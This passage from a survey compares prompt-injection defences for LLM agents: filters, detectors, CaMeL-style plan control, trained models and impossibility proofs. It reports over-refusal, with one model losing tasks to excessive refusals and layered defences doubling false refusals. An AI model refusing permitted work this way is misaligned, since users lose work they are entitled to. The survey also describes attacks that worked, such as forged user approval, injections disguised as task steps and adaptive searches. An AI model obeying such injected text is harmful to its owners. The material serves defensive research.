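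A password has to stay secret through every attempt to extract it. A single leak gives the attacker access until someone changes the password, and the owner may not notice the leak. Moving the password into a vector wouldn't solve this, because if the model could recover the password well enough to use it, the right request might make the model write it out.

The usual advice is therefore to keep the password away from the model. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and lists database credentials among the things developers must not put there. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as settings that an attacker may recover. An assistant that has to check a calendar can call ordinary software that supplies the password itself. An injection might still make the assistant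 misuse the calendar, but it could not extract a password that the model never received.

This works because the assistant needs only what the password unlocks, not the password itself. It does need the doctor's address, which it has to write in the message to the courier. Developers can limit how much personal information the assistant retrieves for each task, but it still has to judge what to do with the information it does retrieve.

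## How do built-in defences compare with filters and limits around the model?

A password is safest when ordinary software holds it and the model never sees it. Developers can also defend against prompt injection without changing the model, by controlling what reaches it or what it can do. Some external defences delete injected text before the model reads it, some block text that looks suspicious, and others let the model read everything but restrict what the text can influence. All of them can let attacks through and interfere with legitimate work.

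### Deleting the injection

DataFilter, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, cleans outside text before the main model reads it (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*). If the owner of the email assistant asks for a summary of a supplier's message, DataFilter receives both the request and the message. It needs the request because a sentence can be essential to one task and irrelevant to another. An early version that received only the outside text stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless instructions.

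Wang and colleagues build each training example by taking a task and its data from a public collection, inserting an unrelated task somewhere in the data, and using the original data as the target. At first, a filter trained this way sometimes added a made-up ending to the text after deleting an injection. They therefore cut some of the training texts short, which taught the filter to stop where its input stopped. When a tool returns structured data, the software filters each field separately and then reassembles them, so that the filter can't break the format.

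*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes text more selectively. It trains a classifier to label the tokens that belong to instructions aimed at an AI system, and the software deletes only those tokens, so "please pay by Friday" stays in an email to a person. The classifier isn't given the owner's request. It has only 279 million parameters and was deliberately designed to be unable to follow instructions, which makes it harder to hijack.

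CommandSans reduced the success rate of a static attack on GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 34.7% to 5.8%, and a second version trained on more examples reduced it to 3.5%. Neither version lowered utility. Both gave little protection on BIPIA's questions about code, where CommandSans removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. The experts had the source code but not the classifier's weights, and could see which words it removed. Only two strategies worked. One broke up words with punctuation, and retraining stopped it. The other presented the attacker's request as a third party's compliance rules, and succeeded in one of 360 submissions. The researchers consider vulnerability to this kind of rewording a limitation of any method that looks for instructions.

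### Detecting an injection and blocking the text

*DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector built around a model deliberately made vulnerable to prompt injection. The detector gives this model a code to repeat, followed by the text to check. If the model fails to repeat the code, something in the text has probably distracted it, and the detector raises an alarm. Training alternates between finding injections that escape detection and improving the detector against them. In its developers' tests, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks.

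*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a method that needs no special training (a security company has the same name). An off-the-shelf language model checks whether the text contains an injection and, if so, outputs the injected text. Ordinary software then finds the closest matching passage and removes it.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the main model each time. They wrote their own version of PromptArmor because its code was not available. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, and Tool Filter makes the agent choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside text. The last column gives the most successful of four static attacks:

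| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.5% | 21.8% |
| Tool Filter | 68.0% | 6.9% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% |

DataSentinel's false alarms stopped the agent from doing more than half of its usual work, and most attacks still got through. Its developers had tested it on seven fixed tasks, which probably look quite different from an agent's tool outputs. In Das and colleagues' tests, another detector blocked every attack but reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 69.1% to 7.2%. Blocking a whole tool output because of one suspicious sentence often removes information the agent needs to continue.

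CommandSans doesn't belong in this table, although it was also tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In its tests, the undefended agent completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 81.4% in Wang and colleagues' run, and the attack used against that agent succeeded less often. A difference of a few points between CommandSans and DataFilter therefore means very little.

### Restricting what the text can influence

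CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not try to recognise injections. It works like this, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step depends on outside text, a separate, quarantined model extracts the required value. It can't give the planning model instructions.
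4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Priya's latest email. The planning model writes a program to find the email, extract the address and send the contract. An injection in the email can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still cause the quarantined model to extract the attacker's address. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block sending the contract to anyone who isn't on its list of permitted readers.

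CaMeL's protection depends on good policies, and an injection can still make a summary misleading without changing any tool call. But an attacker can't add a step to a fixed plan by rewording the attack, which is an advantage over defences that have to recognise hostile text. Das and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 67–77% of tasks securely.

### Under adaptive attack

Wang and colleagues also tested DataFilter against the genetic search used in the retests of published defences. The search succeeded in 83% of AgentDojo cases against DataFilter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Hand-written attacks addressed to the filter had succeeded at most 1% of the time.

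SecPO is the closest built-in defence for comparison because Chen and colleagues tested it with the same search, which succeeded in only 8.8% of cases, though the underlying models differed. The SecPO tests also repeated the user's request, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the search succeeded 95% of the time in Wang and colleagues' results when repetition was the only defence. On this evidence, the best published training method is much more secure than the best filter, but older training methods such as Meta SecAlign, which failed against the same kind of search, are not.

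An attack that needs far fewer resources can still get past some detectors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model keep a ranked list of injections, consider why the best ones worked, and write new ones. The attacker didn't know which defence it faced and learned only how many attempts succeeded. PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28% of these through. Of the five defences that had kept the static attack's success rate near zero, only Progent withstood the new one. Progent limits which tools the agent may use, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection.

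The attacks worked best when users didn't specify the action, as when the owner tells the assistant to do whatever the travel office asks. These requests are also the hardest for a restrictive defence to support, because nobody can list the permitted actions before reading the message.

### The same sentence in three tasks

Suppose a user's landlord writes, "Disregard my last letter and pay the balance by Friday." If the user asks the assistant to translate the letter, the translation has to include that sentence. If she asks for a summary, the assistant should report the demand without obeying it. If she asks the assistant to deal with the letter, it may need to make the payment. A filter that always deletes the sentence prevents the assistant from doing any of these tasks correctly, even though the letter is not an attack.

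Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence: having the model disregard instructions in data, process them as data, or follow them when they are consistent with what the user asked. SecPO trains models for the first goal. Chen and colleagues consider the third an open problem and warn that an instruction can look relevant to a task even if the user has not authorised it.

How an input should be cleaned also depends on the agent's purpose. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out that a security assistant may need to analyse an injection that a travel planner should never follow. They built a profile of each agent from its employer's policies, its role and its configuration, and used that profile when cleaning the input. Their method protected agents in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter, with similar utility.

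The test cases from *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, which show whether a model obeyed, processed or ignored inserted text, can measure how often a defence loses text that the user wanted. Hermon and colleagues define

$$\text{security} = 1 - \text{share obeyed}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{share ignored}$$

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both measures:

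| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Fidelity alone is easy to achieve because a model that translates the inserted question counts as faithful even if it also answers it. This is partly why undefended Llama scores so well.

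Defences with similar security can lose very different amounts of content. Hermon and colleagues examined the cases in which undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the inserted text. With Meta SecAlign, the model processed the text correctly in 54.0% of these cases and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the text correctly in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%, so a translator using DefensiveTokens would lose many more sentences. Reasoning seems to lose less content. At the highest common setting, it raised security by an average of 12.6 points over each model's baseline, while fidelity fell by 0.9.

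Agents lost content as well. In 252 scenarios with tools, Meta SecAlign's 70B model scored 98.0% on security but only 31.7% on fidelity. Some of that loss came from the underlying model, which scored 44.0% on fidelity without a defence. Gemini 3 Flash reached 100% security and 72.6% fidelity. All these tests used fixed injections, so the security figures are probably too high.

All four defences that Hermon and colleagues applied to these models were built-in. Filters would have the same problem more obviously, since the main model can't translate a sentence that a filter has deleted. CommandSans removes instructions to AI systems by design, even when the owner wants them translated. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that CommandSans may also mistake the "shall" of a legal document for such an instruction. This is untested, however, and Das and colleagues found no significant loss of utility in their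 own benchmarks.

### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo makes restrictive defences look better than they are, because an agent can plan 91 of its 97 tasks fully before reading anything. For instance, an agent told to pay a particular bill can plan in advance to open the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that can't be planned this way. Each requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks average about seven steps and cover shopping, software projects and everyday errands.

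The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model. ProtectAI is another detector. DRIFT makes an initial plan like CaMeL's but can approve some changes to it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
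| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o or any of the other three models in the main comparison, because its program can't respond to information that arrives later. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent had trouble assigning permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly all the useful tools. The detectors ProtectAI and PIGuard could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard 2 raised few false alarms, but when it caught an injection, it discarded the whole tool output, including what the agent needed.

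A low ASR therefore says little by itself. An agent that can't buy shoes for its owner can't buy them for an attacker either.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance of the defences, but the comparison makes it look better than it is. Its underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, completed only 10.0% of the tasks without the fine-tuning, so much of the improvement must come from something other than security, as in the AgentDojo results. Li and colleagues also used one standard attack and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They told every agent not to ask the user for confirmation, which let the tasks run without interruption but removed a safeguard that a real product might include.

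Built-in defences can also be overcautious. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller, undefended Qwen3.6-27B. They inspected the failures and found that excessive refusals contributed substantially. Opus 5.0 was eight tasks behind GPT-5.5 but only one behind Qwen. The products differ in many other ways, so the scores alone can't show how much the security training reduced utility. Still, a commercial model's low attack success rate may partly reflect tasks it refused.

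### Who can install each kind

Training a defence into a model requires access to its weights, which most teams that build applications don't have, as Barach (2026) notes in *ResumeShield*. They use a model through an API and get whatever protection its developer provides. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL to companies in this position because it sits outside the model, which they can't retrain.

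A built-in defence also has to be trained again for each new model, though this takes less compute if saved attacks are reused. With the attacks saved from SecPO's first run, training a model more than three times as large took seven hours on eight GPUs, about a fifth of the first run's GPU time. Once trained, the model needs no extra step at run time, and a compressed version of it fits on a single high-end consumer GPU.

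External defences work with any model, but they run every time new outside text arrives. Wang and colleagues estimate from public prices and speeds that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and about half a second to each AgentDojo task. For GPT-4o, this increased the running time from 3.0 to 3.6 seconds. The extra work for the developer may be a bigger drawback. DataFilter performs poorly when the user's message is very long, so the developer has to extract a short version of the request. CaMeL requires the developer to redesign more of the system and write policies for what each tool may do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's plans inherit features of Python that make it hard to verify in advance where information can flow.

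### Adding layers

The case for layers is that an attack has to get past all of them. With a filter in front of a trained model,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

If the filter misses 10% of injections and the model follows 10% of those that reach it, only 1% succeed. But injections that get past the filter may also be harder for the model to recognise. If the model follows half of them, 5% succeed.

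The attacks that beat different defences look alike. Wang and colleagues found that the injections that got past DataFilter could be disguised as a necessary step in the user's task, and Chen and colleagues found the same disguise among the attacks that beat SecPO. The compliance rules that got past CommandSans were similar. If a filter and a model both judge text by how plausible it sounds, the same attack could easily get past both. EchoLeak also got past several external defences in a row.

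*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much layered defences help against harmful requests from users, rather than indirect injection. The defence marks the user's message as data, reminds the model of its safety obligations, and then has the model review its own answer in a fresh context. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. False refusals are refusals of safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

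| Defence | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, up to ten adaptive attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| All layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The layers gave the best protection but still failed nearly half the time, and false refusals doubled because every layer that can reject a request adds its own mistakes. Most of the attacker's success came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded with 41.

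The order of the layers also matters. In an earlier design, a classifier decided which requests were risky enough to need the other protections. It passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A quick first check saves time, but any harmful request it misses skips the later layers.

Layers should therefore fail for different reasons. A rule that the assistant needs the owner's approval to send attachments to a new address does not depend on how the email is worded. It protects the contract even if an injection fools both the filter and the model, though the owner could still approve the wrong message. A looser restriction may not prevent leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where an injection can still leak data in a normal-looking message. Chen and colleagues recommend combining robust models,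 detectors and sandboxes, and note that sandboxes people believed were secure have also failed.

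## Could a built-in defence ever be complete?

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through. Better training may close many of these gaps, but several groups have tried to prove that some are permanent. Some argue from how a model represents text, others from what an agent can know about who authorised a request, and others from how much computing a filter can do.

### The inseparability theorem

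The theorem from Pant and colleagues concerns models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data. It is about control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to memory. These may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on its wording or encoding. For trusted instructions *s* and any two untrusted texts *u* and *u*′ with the same meaning, the property requires

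$$C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

where *C* gives the probability of each control decision. If the email assistant refuses to forward a contract when a stranger asks in English, it must also refuse when the stranger asks in French or adds a string of meaningless characters.

The theorem has three premises:

- Untrusted text enters the computation that produces control decisions.
- The model can work out where a text came from only through representations that trusted and untrusted text share.
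- People can express the same request in an unlimited number of ways, and only a finite amount of training teaches the model to treat them alike.

Shared representations limit how well any detector can tell the two kinds of text apart. If a detector sees them equally often, its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

The total variation distance is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical representations and 1 if their representations never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

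The main step of the proof is that nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat a new wording of a request like the wordings it saw in training. Good behaviour in training therefore can't guarantee good behaviour on the new wording. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee the property.

This is sound as a claim about guarantees, but modest, because the same reasoning applies to any skill learned from examples. The proof ends with a stronger claim, that the property fails on the unseen wording, which doesn't follow. A program that has passed a finite number of tests may still add every pair of numbers correctly, and a model that never called a tool would make the same tool decision for every wording.

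The property also differs from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed a stranger's request in every language would satisfy it perfectly.

The premise about overlapping representations is hard to check too. Pant and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between system prompts and user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by the last layer they measured. They take this as a sign that the model can't keep the two apart. But the proof depends on overlap, and this distance can be small even for two groups that never overlap.

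### Do source marks escape the theorem?

Pant and colleagues' proof doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, designs that leave control decisions to outside software, or any model with a permanent source tag that an attacker can't write. They name *ASIDE* as an early example of the tagged kind. An attacker can't forge ASIDE's tag, yet simple fixed attacks still got past the defence more than a quarter of the time. Falling outside the proof doesn't show that a tagged model is secure, since the model still has to learn from a finite set of examples what to do with the tag.

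A newer design uses the source more forcefully. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, give every attention head a set of adjustable gates. When a head divides its attention among earlier tokens, token *j* receives the share

$$a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_j)\, w_j}{\sum_i \sigma(g_i)\, w_i}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight the token would normally get, before the head scales the weights to add up to 1. The learned number *g<sub>j</sub>* depends on the source of that token and the source of the token attending to it, and σ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the owner's request and a stranger's email. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the request gets 91% of the attention and the email gets 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the email.

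Gating Llama 3.3 70B requires training only 46,080 numbers, and the surrounding software supplies the sources. Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer to train attacking models against several targets and reported the best result against each. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against undefended Llama, 82% against Meta SecAlign and 1% against the gated model. With gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b had little to learn from because it succeeded only 3.2% of the time in training, so a better-trained one might succeed more often.

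An attacker with access to the weights did much better, eventually succeeding in at least half the cases. Reaching that rate took roughly three times as much computing as it did against the undefended model. The gates therefore make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Closing them completely in every head would stop the email from influencing the model at all, but then the assistant couldn't summarise it.

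### When authority depends on the facts

Even with perfect source labels, an agent can lack the information it needs for some decisions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A label can correctly identify the email as outside text, but the agent also needs to know whether the approval is real before deciding whether to pay.

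Their theorem compares two situations. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker made it up, but everything the agent can see or check is the same. If the agent pays with probability *p* in one situation, it must pay with probability *p* in the other, so

$$P(\text{pays the attacker}) + P(\text{refuses the genuine claim}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

An agent that pays claims that look like this only 20% of the time will refuse 80% of the genuine ones. No training or architecture can change this relationship, and it would also hold for a human clerk with the same information.

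The theorem applies only when the two situations look the same to the agent. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance system, they no longer do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved such pairs exist in every deployment. They argue only informally that the limit will last, because attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them.

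Their experiments show how much trouble unchecked claims can cause. They told an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it could send mail when appropriate, then gave it tasks that didn't authorise sending any. A second copy of the same model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails designed to get a reply and revised them over up to 15 tries in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge evidence that the user had already given permission. A mail program could often expose the forgery by checking whether the user had ever sent such a message.

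Training against injections didn't help with this kind of judgement. When the user had asked only for emails to be read, Meta SecAlign replied to 88.2% of those that falsely claimed prior authorisation, compared with 54.0% for the undefended Llama model. The false claim raised these rates only slightly, since the models replied to 85.1% and 49.8% of nearly identical emails without it. Both models were poor at recognising the limits of what the user had asked for.

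Clear limits from the user can help a great deal. In another test, a colleague's message asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to write to an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

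### What a fast filter can't see

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter is useful only if it runs much faster than the model it protects. It shows that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve.

Their version squares a number *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*:

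$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

With *n* = 35, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10, the answer is 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup> with 16 and get the same answer in four squarings instead of ten. With very large primes and a huge *t*, the puzzle's maker still has this shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, but the model runs long enough to solve it and carry out the request. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every such prompt without also blocking innocent ones.

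The proof uses an artificial model built to look for these puzzles, so it doesn't show that any commercial model behaves this way. It also concerns harmful requests rather than injections. A rule that no email can authorise a payment would still work, because it doesn't depend on reading the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. This is an argument for built-in defences, because a model that has solved the puzzle can read the request when it decides what to do. The theorem doesn't show that the model would then make the right decision.

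In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give a computer-checked proof that software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do all three of the following: leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every result safe. If prompts are arranged along a line from safe to unsafe, software that changes nothing on the safe side and never makes a sudden jump must also leave the prompt exactly on the border unchanged. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that simply blocks some prompts, because such a filter does make sudden jumps. Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't rule out defences based on training or architecture either.

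### Three goals and two different problems

The SecPO results seem to suggest otherwise. Chen and colleagues conclude that "a model alone can be very robust". Attacks on the SecPO-trained Qwen model succeeded less often and cost more. In AgentDojo, successful genetic searches took an average of 227 queries and $34.90, compared with 109 queries and $5.92 against the undefended model, though only seven attacks on the SecPO model succeeded.

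Chen and colleagues assume that the software tells the model which text to trust. Their definition of prompt injection leaves out cases where the agent has to work this out from context, and they cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper as an example of what they exclude. Their three goals for a defence, applied to the refund email, show how far apart the two problems are:

| Goal | Correct behaviour | What the agent needs |
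|---|---|---|
| Ignore injected text | Carry on with the owner's task and leave the refund request out | A label marking the email as untrusted |
| Process it as data | Report that the sender wants a refund and claims to have approval | The same label |
| Follow it only when authorised | Pay if the approval is genuine | The label and a way to check the approval |

SecPO's low attack success rates are evidence of progress on ignoring injected text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem concerns a different goal, following a request only when someone has authorised it, which SecPO doesn't attempt. The inseparability theorem bears on all three goals, but it rules out only a guarantee of meeting them, so a model that resists most attacks doesn't contradict it.

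The assumption about labels is reasonable for a web page or a stranger's email. It is weaker for an email from someone the user knows, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of trusted text. An attacker may have taken over the sender's account, or the sender may have forwarded a stranger's text without reading it closely.

### Misleading an agent without instructing it

Attackers can also pass off untrusted data as trusted data. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model mistakes part of the body for information from the mail service. If the owner asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Priya's latest email, the assistant might take an attacker's message for hers. It would still be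 doing the owner's task, but it would send the contract to the attacker.

Choi and colleagues tested these attacks on agents whose defences held the success rate of instruction injections to between 0.0% and 0.7%. The data attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. A defence that marks the whole email as data can't prevent this, because the real and forged addresses carry the same mark. Labelling each field separately might help, provided the model followed the labels.

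Finer labels don't help against a plain lie. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that could lead a coding agent to download a package the attacker has chosen. The report needn't contain any instruction. The agent may correctly treat it as data and still decide that the package is necessary, as a human programmer might. The agent might discover this lie by trying to reproduce the bug, but many claims are harder to check.

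### Proved privacy and measured security

Differential privacy offers a kind of assurance that injection defences lack. It limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record, whatever method an attacker uses, including methods not yet invented. The proof depends only on how developers trained the model, so they don't have to guess which attacks to test.

That proof is possible because software can define a training record exactly and add enough noise to hide its influence. The same approach wouldn't suit the email assistant's context, because a summary has to depend on the email, and noise that hid the email's influence would make the summary useless. The guarantee also covers only what the model learned in training, not the logs, stored memories and tool outputs that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list as places where data can leak.

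Researchers have proved some guarantees against related threats. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) improves a certificate for SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses. The certificate assumes that an attack will probably stop working once enough characters change. That assumption suits attacks made of optimised strings, but a persuasive email can still work with a few typos. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers guarantees that extend to an agent's tool calls, but they apply to attackers who tamper with the training data.

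*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes guaranteed robustness against prompt injection as an open problem. SecPO's low attack success rates come from particular searches with limited budgets, so a better search could raise them. The limit set by differential privacy, by contrast, holds however good the attack is. The strongest assurances against injection are narrower and come from software outside the model. CaMeL, for example, prevents an email from adding a step to a fixed plan.
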